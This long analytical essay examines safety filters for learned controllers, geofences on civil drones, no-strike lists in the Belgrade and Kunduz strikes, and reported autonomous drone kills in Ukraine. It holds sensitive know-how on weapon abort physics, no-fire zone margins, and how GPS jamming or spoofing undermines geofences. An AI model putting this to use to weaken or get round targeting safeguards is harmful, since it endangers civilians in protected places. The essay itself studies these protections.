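Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They combined two learning algorithms with four types of filter and five training set-ups, and trained ten agents from different random starting points for each combination they tried. In docking, the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached. Hamilton and colleagues then tested each agent 100 times, with and without the filter.

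These are the results for one algorithm, PPO, and a filter that switches to a simulated backup:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

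Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. This depends partly on chance, because agents with the same training set-up but different random starting points came out differently. A penalty for triggering the filter makes dependence less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it.

Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. With a filter that used a predefined safe set, the unpenalized 2D docking agents succeeded 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. The penalized agents broke it on about one step in 565 and docked 89% of the time.

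Dependence on the filter can be much worse. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. The filter was a standard learner's only protection against collisions, and when they removed it, at least one robot collided in 98.3% of test runs.

They give two reasons. The filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe movement, so the learner associates the unsafe commands with the safe result. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape one.

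To address both problems, the researchers train the policy only on commands that the robots actually carried out. They also invent near-collision states, compute what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to do the same. The resulting policies, using only local sensors, had no collisions in 1,800 test runs across six settings. An earlier remedy, which rewards the policy for respecting the filter's limits, led to collisions in 44% of runs in the four-obstacle setting, and only 11% of its robots reached their goals. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, the new policies brought every drone to its goal without contact.

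Part of the safety argument still holds after the filter is removed. For robots that can change velocity instantly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if a policy never approaches an obstacle more than $\bar\nu$ faster than the filter would allow, it intrudes into the safety margin by at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant in the filter. With $\bar\nu = 0.1$ metres per second and $\alpha = 2$ per second, that is 5 centimetres. Unlike a fixed filter's guarantee, this bound depends on how well the policy has learned. The limit $\bar\nu$ has to hold in every state the robots reach, but researchers can measure it only in the states they sample. When Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 robots in the space instead of three, collisions returned in 7% of runs.

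Oh and colleagues instead leave the filter on. They prove that if a filter blocks only the actions that would make safety impossible, a policy trained and used with it can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limits. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked a stopping manoeuvre allowed no violations during training, and the policies scored at least as well as those trained by standard methods. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety did allow some violations. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter on after training, because its robot policies learn to choose tactics that rarely trigger it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the filter and its penalty made simulated quadrotors and cart-mounted poles much less stable.

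For weapons, keeping the fixed filter on is the better choice, with the copied behaviour as a second layer in case the filter fails. If commanders are allowed to open a zone, testers should also run the policy in simulation with that zone open.

### From aircraft boundaries to weapon effects

The separation between a learned controller and a fixed check applies directly to weapons. Before release, the problem is easier than steering an aircraft because the weapon can always hold fire.

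An unguided bomb has no backup after release, so the release is acceptable only if the whole fall and the explosion would stay clear of the zone even with a gust of wind or a faulty fuze. An aircraft's monitor gets a new position many times a second and can correct for small errors in its model as they appear, but a prediction of where fragments will land gets no such correction. The small overshoots in the g tests did no harm, but a similar error in a model of weapon effects could put fragments inside a hospital's no-fire area.

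A guided weapon keeps some of its options for a while. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it can move its point of impact by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20\cdot t^2$$

metres when $t$ seconds remain. That is 1,000 metres with ten seconds left, but only 90 with three. If its fragments fly 150 metres, an order to abort three seconds before impact may come too late to protect a clinic beside the target. The diverted weapon also has to land somewhere, so the backup needs a map of empty ground as well as a map of forbidden places.

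The X-62A tests provide little evidence of how a filter would cope with an enemy. The safety analysis for an earlier planned test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), excluded adversaries and kept a safety pilot ready to take over. A one-way attack drone has no such pilot. An enemy who knows where a border runs can predict where a drone will make its level turn and place a missile battery there. The drone may then be unable to avoid the missile without crossing the border. Its designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and an uncrewed aircraft should usually respect the border even if it is destroyed as a result.

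## Geofences on civil drones: position error, safety margins and removal

Since 2013, many small civil drones have carried a simpler version of the protection that the X-62A's filter provided, but without a safety pilot or a test range. This protection, called a geofence, is software that compares a vehicle's estimated position with a stored boundary and acts when the vehicle approaches or crosses it. NASA built one, called Safeguard, to meet the safety standards of crewed aviation. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, ran another on its own products for over a decade, then reduced it to a warning on the pilot's screen.

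### Inside or outside

Designers usually store a boundary as a polygon, meaning a list of corner coordinates. To find out whether the drone is inside, the software can draw an imaginary line due east from the drone and count the sides that the line crosses. Each crossing takes the line into or out of the polygon, and its far end is certainly outside, so an odd count means that the drone is inside. For a drone at $(p_x,p_y)$ and a side from $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_2,y_2)$, the line crosses if exactly one of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is greater than $p_y$ and

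$$p_x < x_1 + \frac{(p_y-y_1)(x_2-x_1)}{y_2-y_1}.$$

The "exactly one" condition prevents an error when the line passes through a corner. Without it, a program can count both adjoining sides, or neither, and place a drone on the wrong side of the fence because the drone is at the same latitude as that corner.

Another method adds up the angles an observer at the drone would turn through while watching a point travel once around the boundary. The total is 360 degrees if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. The two methods can disagree if a boundary crosses itself. In the middle of a five-pointed star drawn in one stroke, counting crossings gives "outside" and adding angles gives "inside". Safeguard runs both methods and requires boundaries that don't cross themselves (Young, Dill and colleagues, *Safeguard*).

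### A fence outside the autopilot

Commercial drones typically run the geofence on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so a software crash that sends the drone off course can also stop the geofence. Stevens and Atkins (2016) criticised this arrangement and tested an independent geofence in simulation.

Suppose the autopilot computer fails on one flight in 10,000. A geofence running on that computer would fail on the same flights, which are the ones that need it. If the geofence runs on a separate unit that also fails once in 10,000 flights, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million flights. But the failures are not independent if the two units share a satellite receiver, because a position error would affect both. Safeguard therefore has its own positioning, and the prototype added a network of small ground transmitters as an alternative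 to GPS.

Separation also keeps the part that needs certifying small. Young and colleagues describe a very simple system that constrains a more complex one that would be harder and more expensive to certify.

Before a flight, the operator loads one region to stay inside and any number of regions to stay out of. Safeguard then works out how far the drone could travel after an emergency shutdown and draws a termination line at that distance from each boundary, with a warning line farther from the boundary. When the drone reaches the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone away. If the drone reaches the termination line anyway, Safeguard treats it as out of control and uses a separate connection to cut the motors, open a parachute or force a landing.

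Both lines move with the drone's speed. If air resistance is ignored, a drone at height $h$ and speed $v$ travels

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

after its motors stop. From 30 metres up, that is about 5 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second and 20 metres at 8. A strong tailwind could carry it further. Young and colleagues were still working on wind, and suggested assuming the worst winds in the forecast or forbidding take-off above a threshold.

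Safeguard's developers used formal verification on the functions that detect and predict boundary violations, which exposed awkward geometries. They also ran many randomised simulations, since crashing real drones is expensive. In one set of flights, Safeguard only recorded while an octocopter repeatedly crossed the same boundary. It gave no false alarms and missed no crossings.

In another test, the octocopter flew along a road at 8 metres per second towards a forbidden intersection. It turned back at the warning line three times, each time closer to the intersection because it was flying more slowly. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the termination line, and the drone stayed out of the zone. The landing avoided a crash, but the test therefore did not check how far a drone falls with its motors off.

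Safeguard still depends on correct corner coordinates, so its designers adopted commercial aviation's data standards, which require a record of every change and evidence that the data are accurate, complete and current. Armed forces could apply the same standards to a no-strike list. In later NASA flight tests, Ancel (2024) kept the safety system separate from the autopilot and added a running estimate of risk, with emergency actions that the software or the pilot could start.

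### What the margin costs

Take a clinic with a protected circle of 100 metres' radius, and a one-way attack drone whose reported position may be wrong by up to 200 metres. The drone covers 150 metres before the system reacts, and its warhead has effects out to 50 metres. These numbers are only illustrative. In the worst case all three distances point towards the clinic, so the software has to react when the reported position comes within

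$$R = 100 + 200 + 150 + 50 = 500 \text{ metres}$$

of the centre. The radius is five times larger and the area 25 times larger, at 79 hectares instead of 3.

The margin should be the full sum, 400 metres, because a guarantee has to hold even when all the errors fall in the same direction. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would reduce the margin to 255 metres and halve the closed area. That method would also be wrong here because the 150 metres are a distance that the drone covers every time.

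If such clinics are scattered at random, averaging one per square kilometre, the bare circles cover about 3% of the ground and the widened ones 54%. Two clinics 900 metres apart leave a 700-metre corridor between the bare circles and none between the widened ones. Margins also shrink permitted areas. A square search area one kilometre across, with a 400-metre margin inside each edge, is reduced to a square 200 metres across, or 4% of the original area.

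Better navigation recovers much of this space. With a position error of 10 metres, the radius drops to 310 metres and the circles cover 26% of the ground. The distance travelled before the system reacts is then the largest part of the margin, so a drone that slows down near a zone can safely go closer.

Making zones too small also creates risks. General Aviation News (2023) reported on a study that found 24 occasions between 2018 and 2021 when drones came within 500 feet of piloted aircraft around Dallas-Fort Worth airport. Most happened within 1.5 miles of a runway approach or departure zone. For the riskiest runways, the researchers proposed an exclusion zone that reaches 3.5 miles out from each end, instead of roughly one mile.

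### When the reported position is wrong

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach a receiver, so a jammer can drown them in noise. Buildings can also block or reflect them. A jammed receiver usually loses its fix, which the software can detect. False signals are more dangerous because the receiver may report a wrong position with a small estimated error, and the geofence software then checks that position against the boundary as if it were correct.

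Without satellites, a drone can estimate its movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then speed to get position, so a small constant error in acceleration, $b$, becomes a position error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

after $t$ seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The 200-metre allowance in the clinic example runs out after 200 seconds. An accelerometer ten times better extends that only to about ten and a half minutes, because the error grows with the square of time. Gyroscope errors grow faster still. They make the software misjudge which way is down and mistake part of gravity for acceleration.

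A well-designed fence widens its zones as the position estimate becomes less accurate. With a starting error of 5 metres and the other numbers as before, the circle around the clinic has a radius of 305 metres when the satellite signal disappears and 755 metres five minutes later. Eventually the circles cover the whole map and the weapon can't fire at all. This is the right result, but it depends on the software detecting that the position is unreliable. If it receives false satellite signals, it may keep using the small circle.

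Comparing independent sources of position helps, and Young and colleagues wanted a second source because the cheap sensors on most drones aren't reliable enough for safety-critical work. Their ground transmitters suit a delivery company well, but an army would struggle to install them behind enemy lines, and they also depend on radio.

### Fail-safe behaviour with a warhead

Bringing the aircraft down is a reasonable last resort for a small camera drone over an empty road. An armed drone is harder to make safe because a forced landing may leave live explosives where a child could find them. Cutting the motors drops the drone at a location that isn't known exactly, and returning home requires the position estimate that has just failed.

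The best course is probably to lock the fuze at once and fly to ground that planners chose in advance for being empty, while the inertial estimate is still accurate enough. In the example above, the drone has 200 seconds before its error exceeds the allowance. At 50 metres per second it can cover 10 kilometres in that time, so every point on its route must be within 10 kilometres of a disposal area.

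The military objection to stopping a weapon from firing when it loses satellite signals is that an enemy could then protect a tank column with a jammer. Commanders will be tempted to let the weapon fire anyway, using its last good position or its camera. But if jamming is constant, a fence that stops applying when signals are jammed gives almost no protection. Better navigation is the only real solution, and until a force has it, some targets will have to wait or be attacked with another weapon.

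### DJI's zones and who could open them

DJI introduced its zones voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had drone rules. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, and the company responded with what it called a mandatory update. Kedmey (2015) reported that the update would disable DJI drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and fence off more than 10,000 airports. Later that year, DJI added live data on temporary restrictions to a system that already kept drones away from prisons and power plants, according to Leswing (2015).

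People with a legitimate reason to fly could ask DJI to unlock a zone by sending proof of permission, and a DJI employee read every application. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, the company's policy chief, Adam Welsh, told Hollister that staff tried to answer within an hour, around the clock. Police and fire services had a special programme, though it could still fail when a pilot worked in a different area or changed logins. In some zones, pilots could lift the restriction themselves.

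On 13 January 2025, DJI changed its American no-fly zones to "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maps (DJI, 2025). The app still shows an alert, but the pilot can keep flying. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible, and none had made geofences compulsory. The FAA had introduced automated approvals for flights near airports, and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies the drone. A roof surveyor could get FAA approval instantly and then miss the permitted time slot while waiting for DJI. The old zones also followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps. DJI added in a follow-up post that the earlier European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

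DJI's strongest argument for removing the fences is that they delayed rescue work. Welsh told Hollister that firefighters had lost minutes or hours getting drones unlocked in disaster areas, though DJI could not name a case in which a delay had led to a death. The company also considered keeping hard fences around the most sensitive sites, but decided that this would still take responsibility away from the pilot. This reason is less convincing, because ordinary work such as roof surveys rarely takes place over sites like the White House.

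DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), which quotes him, notes that pilots can switch off Remote ID, the replacement for geofencing, on drones under 250 grams. The lightest models therefore lost geofencing without gaining reliable identification. Hunterbrook, a publisher affiliated with an investment fund, warned in *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* that hundreds of protected sites might have to buy their own counter-drone equipment.

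DJI itself removed its geofence, through a software update, because handling the exceptions had become a burden. An army could face the same pressure to remove a no-fire area that opens only with approval from headquarters, if approvals are slow and most requests are reasonable. It can reduce that pressure by assigning enough staff to handle approvals, which is much safer than making the zone advisory.

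### Incidents before and after

Days before DJI removed its geofences, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and damaged its wing. The fences were still in place, so their removal can't have caused the accident. DJI told Hollister that it had put a zone over the fires that pilots could unlock themselves, and that drones receive temporary zones only after connecting to the internet. Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the aircraft's path that day seems to have stayed outside the restricted airspace, so the fence might not have prevented the collision anyway.

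Drone sightings near airports rise every summer, so a fair comparison uses the same quarter in different years. The Debrief gives 327 reports to the FAA for January to March 2024 and 411 for the same months of 2025, most of which came after the removal. That is a rise of about 26%, but Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 320 for early 2026, with the fences still gone. A rise caused by the removal would probably have lasted, particularly as pilots had to install the update themselves and some presumably did so late.

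Sightings are a poor measure of incursions, though, because they cover drones of every make and many are unconfirmed. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The airport figures also leave out flights over prisons and power plants.

Wildfire figures are harder to interpret. The US Forest Service (2026) counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in seven earlier years combined. Two Los Angeles fires that began before the geofence removal accounted for 184 of the 218. The remaining 34 are nearly double the earlier yearly average of 18, but crews watching more closely for drones could explain the increase.

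The fences had let some flights through even when they were in force. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, used Remote ID receivers to track drones, mostly DJI models, before the change. Near Daytona Beach airport, 161 of 335 flights went above the height limit on the FAA's map, and near Terre Haute 99 of 376 did. Some of these pilots may have had separate permission. An earlier study at Daytona Beach found several drones within a nautical mile of the airport, and AOPA, a pilots' association, reported that DJI's fence might have stopped only two of them.

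ASSURE's researchers still predicted that removing the geofences would increase incursions. They are probably right about drone pilots who stray by accident, because a geofence stops those pilots most easily. The size of the increase is unknown. Repeating the Remote ID measurements at the same airports would test this prediction much better than counting sightings, because the receivers also record drones that no aircraft pilot notices.

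## Protected buildings that were struck: Belgrade 1999 and Kunduz 2015

American forces struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. People chose both targets and crews released the weapons; no learned policy was involved. In both wars the United States kept a list of places its forces should not attack. The embassy was listed at an address it had left three years earlier. The hospital was listed correctly, but the crew took off without the list, and nobody at headquarters noticed that the target's coordinates were on it.

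### How the CIA located the wrong building

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 over its repression in Kosovo. That March, CIA officers began considering an attack on the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supplied the Yugoslav military. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates.

In June 1999, the American diplomat Thomas Pickering explained to the Chinese government how an intelligence officer had tried to locate the directorate (*Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering*, 1999). Pickering said the officer had three maps, none of which showed the building. The officer knew the addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, so he or she drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there matched those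 on the parallel streets.

The method works only if neighbouring streets start numbering at the same line, use similar intervals and put odd numbers on the same side. Some of those assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade, and the method led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

The US military teaches this technique for finding distant points on the ground. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the technique gives only an approximate location and should not be used for air strikes. He admitted in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that the CIA reviewed the target at three meetings and nobody asked how the officer had located it. The file that went to the military carried no warning, so the military's reviewers took the location as accurate.

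On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy. The aircraft, crew and bombs all performed as planned. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 embassy staff.

### Why the checks did not flag the embassy

Reviewers searched several databases for protected sites near the target, including a "no-hit list" of buildings to avoid. Every database that listed the embassy still had its location from before 1996, about four miles away. Satellite images showed an office building with no visible flag or seal.

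US officials had visited the new Chinese embassy, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its location, but nobody entered the location in the databases. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets, so analysts paid little attention to places that were not targets. Managers gave database upkeep a low priority and often cut it first when resources were tight.

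Another check compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those that a mapping analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this process circular, because it could detect a typing error but not a wrong building. The no-hit list had a similar weakness, because its compilers had not built it independently of the target database, and both contained the same outdated address. A geofence that runs on the autopilot's own processor has the same problem, since a single fault disables both the autopilot and the geofence.

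One intelligence officer, who had no part in selecting the target, suspected a mistake. The officer remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building, and telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May. That evening the officer found information that supported the suspicion, but left for a training course without managing to pass it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the bombing was set for that night and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. Nobody in these calls suspected that the building was an embassy, and the people in Naples later said they had understood it to be a legitimate target even if it wasn't the headquarters.

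John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999) that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9% of them, with this one failure among more than 900 targets struck. That figure measures how often analysts found the building they wanted, not how well the no-hit list caught their mistakes. Measuring the list's performance would require knowing how often somebody proposed a protected building by accident and how many of those proposals the list stopped, which would be none out of one if the embassy was the only case.

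### China's rejection of the explanation

China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) gives five objections. It says the United States must have known where the embassy was, and knew the general layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. It also says that using an army field method to locate an air target made no sense, that American target databases are updated often and clearly separate targets from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable for the whole review process to have missed the error.

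The two governments partly agree on the first objection, because Pickering also said that American officials knew the address. They disagree about whether anyone who knew it helped choose the target. Pickering said that investigators had found no evidence of this, that the database errors went back to 1997, and that Washington needed China's support in the UN Security Council to end the war. Staff of a congressional committee separately interviewed the officer who made the late calls and the people who answered them, and the committee's chairman said the evidence so far suggested miscommunication.

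These are decent arguments, but all the inquiries were American, and China kept asking for a fuller one. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

### An automatic block with the wrong address

If the bomber had carried a fixed filter that blocked bomb releases on listed coordinates, the filter would still have allowed this strike, because the embassy's listed location was four miles from the aim point. Widening the margin to cover that distance would have been impractical, since a circle with a four-mile radius covers about 130 square kilometres. The filter would also have protected the old site, where there was no longer an embassy.

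If the list had contained the embassy's correct address, the same filter would have stopped the attack even if nobody had discovered the mistake about house numbers. The main attraction of an automatic block is that it checks where a bomb will land, regardless of why someone aimed it there. However, the intended target, the directorate, was about 300 metres from the embassy, so a margin wider than that would also have prevented these bombs from being used against it.

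A different fixed rule could have worked even with the outdated list. Hamre suggested that each target file should describe how analysts had located the target, with stricter standards for city office buildings than for targets such as oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from above. He believed that senior officers would have questioned the Belgrade target if they had known how it was located. Software could enforce this standard by rejecting any urban target whose file lacks an approved method and a maximum location error. The rule doesn't require anybody to know where the embassy is, but it does depend on honest entries in the file.

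If China was right that the embassy bombing was deliberate, a no-fire zone would have been little help. Someone with enough influence to put the embassy on the target list could presumably also have kept it off the no-hit list.

### Kunduz: a correct list that the crew did not have

Taliban fighters took most of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran a trauma hospital there, sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and NATO recipients. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, later confirmed that his headquarters had received them and passed them to subordinate headquarters. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, released in 2016, adds that the hospital was correctly entered in the no-strike database.

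The aircraft that attacked it was an AC-130, a gunship that circles its target and fires from the side. Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, described what went wrong before it fired:

1. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack. The crew left without the usual briefing and without the no-strike locations. The troops turned out not to need the aircraft, and it was diverted to Kunduz.
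2. Its electronics failed in flight. The crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages, so nobody could send them the missing list that way.
3. Near Kunduz the crew believed that a missile had been aimed at them, and moved out to an orbit about eight miles from the area. Some of the targeting systems were less accurate at that distance.
4. Afghan troops planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents held. An American controller on the ground radioed its correct coordinates, but when the crew entered them, the aircraft's systems pointed to an open field more than 300 metres away from it.
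5. The crew looked for a large building near the field and found the hospital, which roughly fitted the description of the headquarters.

If the pointing error was purely angular, an error of only about 1.3 degrees would have put the sensors 300 metres off at eight miles. At two miles, the same error would have put them about 75 metres off, probably close enough for the crew to find the right building.

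The crew could have corrected the mistake when the gunship returned to its original orbit and the coordinates lined up with the intelligence headquarters. Instead they trusted a verbal description that seemed to fit the hospital, about 400 metres away, even though they had seen no hostile activity there. The American ground commander who requested the attack couldn't see either building and relied mainly on what his Afghan partners told him.

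### What headquarters could have checked

One minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram airfield that they were about to attack, and gave the hospital's coordinates as their target. Headquarters knew the hospital's coordinates and had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there realised that the target's coordinates were the hospital's.

Campbell said that the lack of video and electronic messages had added to the confusion, and that staff at Bagram believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. He also said that US forces had no single system for vetting proposed targets against the no-strike list, which he considered a systemic fault. Somebody had to recognise the coordinates at night and in a hurry, although a computer can compare one position with thousands of entries in well under a second.

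The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2:19, but the headquarters and the special operations commander did not understand what was happening until 2:37. Campbell says the aircraft had stopped firing by then, while according to Central Command's later summary, the ground commander halted the attack at about 2:38. On either account, more than half of the roughly 29-minute attack came after the first call.

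### Deaths, findings and MSF's objections

Campbell initially reported 30 deaths and 37 injuries. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, including 14 of its own staff. Central Command's summary gives both the investigation's finding of at least 30 deaths and MSF's later count, and says that nobody has independently verified the numbers.

The military investigation blamed human error, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment. It found that nobody in the aircrew or the ground force knew the target was a hospital, and that the personnel who requested and carried out the strike had not taken appropriate steps to verify the target. Investigators identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Commanders concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, a term Central Command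 says is typically reserved for intentional acts. The punishments were administrative, such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining.

MSF (2016) rejected that reasoning. Meinie Nicolai, president of its Belgian section, argued that an attack doesn't have to be intentional to be a grave breach of humanitarian law, and said it was "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the Kunduz attack. MSF also considered the punishments far too light, and said that victims' families could neither sue the US military nor claim compensation.

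MSF's main demand was an investigation by someone other than the attacker. On 7 October 2015, four days after the attack, it called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates alleged breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The commission was willing to investigate, but MSF (2015) reported in November that neither the American nor the Afghan government had consented. The request was still unanswered when the US military released its own report the next year.

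MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the strike looked like an attack "with a purpose to kill and destroy", but MSF acknowledged that it had no view from the cockpit or of the military chain of command. The account of the sensors and the mistaken building therefore comes almost entirely from the US military. Its admission that the hospital was correctly entered on the no-strike list is more credible, because it makes the military look worse.

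### An automatic block with no list on board

A filter on the gunship would have had nothing to compare the target with. In the notation used for filters, a shot passes if its predicted effects $F$ do not overlap the stored forbidden places $Z$. With no list loaded, a careless program sets $Z=\emptyset$, and then

$$F\cap Z=\emptyset$$

is true for every possible shot. The filter would have approved the attack on the hospital and recorded no violation.

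A careful program treats a missing no-fire list as a fault and keeps the guns locked. That would have saved the hospital, but it would also have made the gunship useless in the emergency it was launched for, and crews would soon have demanded a way to override the lock. It is better to keep a dated copy of the list on the aircraft and refresh it before each flight. A crew that leaves too quickly to refresh it would still have yesterday's list. MSF had sent its coordinates four days before the attack, so yesterday's list would probably have been good enough if staff had entered them promptly.

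### An automatic block with the wrong aim point

Now suppose the gunship did have the list. Whether a block would have worked depends on which position it checked.

| Position that the block checks | Where it was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates that the ground controller radioed | The intelligence headquarters, about 400 metres from the hospital | Allows the attack |
| Aim point computed from eight miles away | Possibly 300 metres or more from the true aim point | May allow the attack |
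| Aim point computed after the return to the original orbit | The hospital | Blocks the attack |

The first design is the easiest to build, since the coordinates are already in the computer, but it checks what the crew were asked to attack instead of what they were about to hit. A useful block has to check where the guns are aimed and widen its zones when the sensors become less accurate, just as a geofence needs a wider margin when its position estimate gets worse.

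The last row applies to the actual attack. The crew had the hospital's correct coordinates a minute before they fired, so a block that had its list loaded and checked the real aim point would almost certainly have stopped them. A zone of 100 or 200 metres around the hospital would still have left the intended building, about 400 metres away, open to attack.

An automatic check at Bagram could have done the same job without a list on the aircraft, because the radio still worked. But a warning sent after the crew announce their target has to arrive within a minute. A dependable block would require the guns to stay locked until headquarters had run the check and replied, which would also delay every legitimate attack.

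The crew might have overridden a block, especially since headquarters thought troops were in danger. But a message identifying the target as a listed hospital would have given them information that, according to the investigation, none of them had. With it, they probably would not have kept firing for half an hour.

### An aid convoy in Gaza

The same kind of failure has happened since. In one of the best-documented cases, on 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars in Gaza belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military. The military's inquiry, published four days later, found that the officers responsible had wrongly believed the cars were carrying Hamas gunmen, and the military dismissed two of the officers. The charity's logo was on the roofs of the cars, but it was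 not visible on the drone's camera at night.

A no-strike list of buildings would not have protected these cars, because they were moving. Blocking the strike would have required a temporary no-fire zone along the agreed route for the hours of the journey, and somebody would have had to load it into the drone's software before the convoy set out.

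## Drones in Ukraine that choose targets inside a set area

In two attacks during the war in Ukraine, no person seems to have judged the particular target, unlike in the aid convoy attack, where Israeli officers misjudged particular cars. People chose a place and a kind of target beforehand, and software picked what to hit. One attack reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. The other killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

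### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Bakhmut attack became public about two years after it happened. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the first report, in New Scientist, to 10 June 2026. The magazine had spoken to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at an embassy press event.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays an account in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on. From then on, they had no radio link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews who flew piloted drones over the area afterwards put the result at "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

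The people who launched the drones chose the area and the operating mode. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes their decision as permission for the drones to attack anything the software identifies inside that area. This permits more than a US kill box does, because an attacker in a kill box must still establish that a lorry is military.

Kokhanovskyy doesn't seem to have said which categories the software could recognise. "Everything it sees" can't be literally true, because the camera also sees objects that aren't targets, such as trees. The reported losses suggest categories for people and vehicles, but it matters whether the category for people was "soldier" or just "person". If it was "person", the software did not distinguish fighters from anyone else, and only the choice of area protected civilians.

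It's also unclear what kept the drones inside the area. A software boundary needs a working position estimate, which is hard to maintain under heavy jamming. The battery sets only a loose physical limit. A quadcopter with ten minutes of flight left at 15 metres per second can reach any point within 9 kilometres, an area of about 250 square kilometres.

### How far to trust the account

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, and traces the whole claim to Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has an interest in their reputation, although admitting to a test that may have broken national policy would be an unusual way to promote them.

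No camera recorded the strikes. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, investigators concluded that the drones had caused the deaths. Their conclusion is plausible, but artillery and piloted drones also kill people and burn trucks on that front.

The account also doesn't explain what happened to most of the drones. Ten took off, and the reported losses come to about three. Several drones may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed or attacked a tree stump. A list of where all ten exploded would be better evidence of how well the software recognizes targets than the three successes are.

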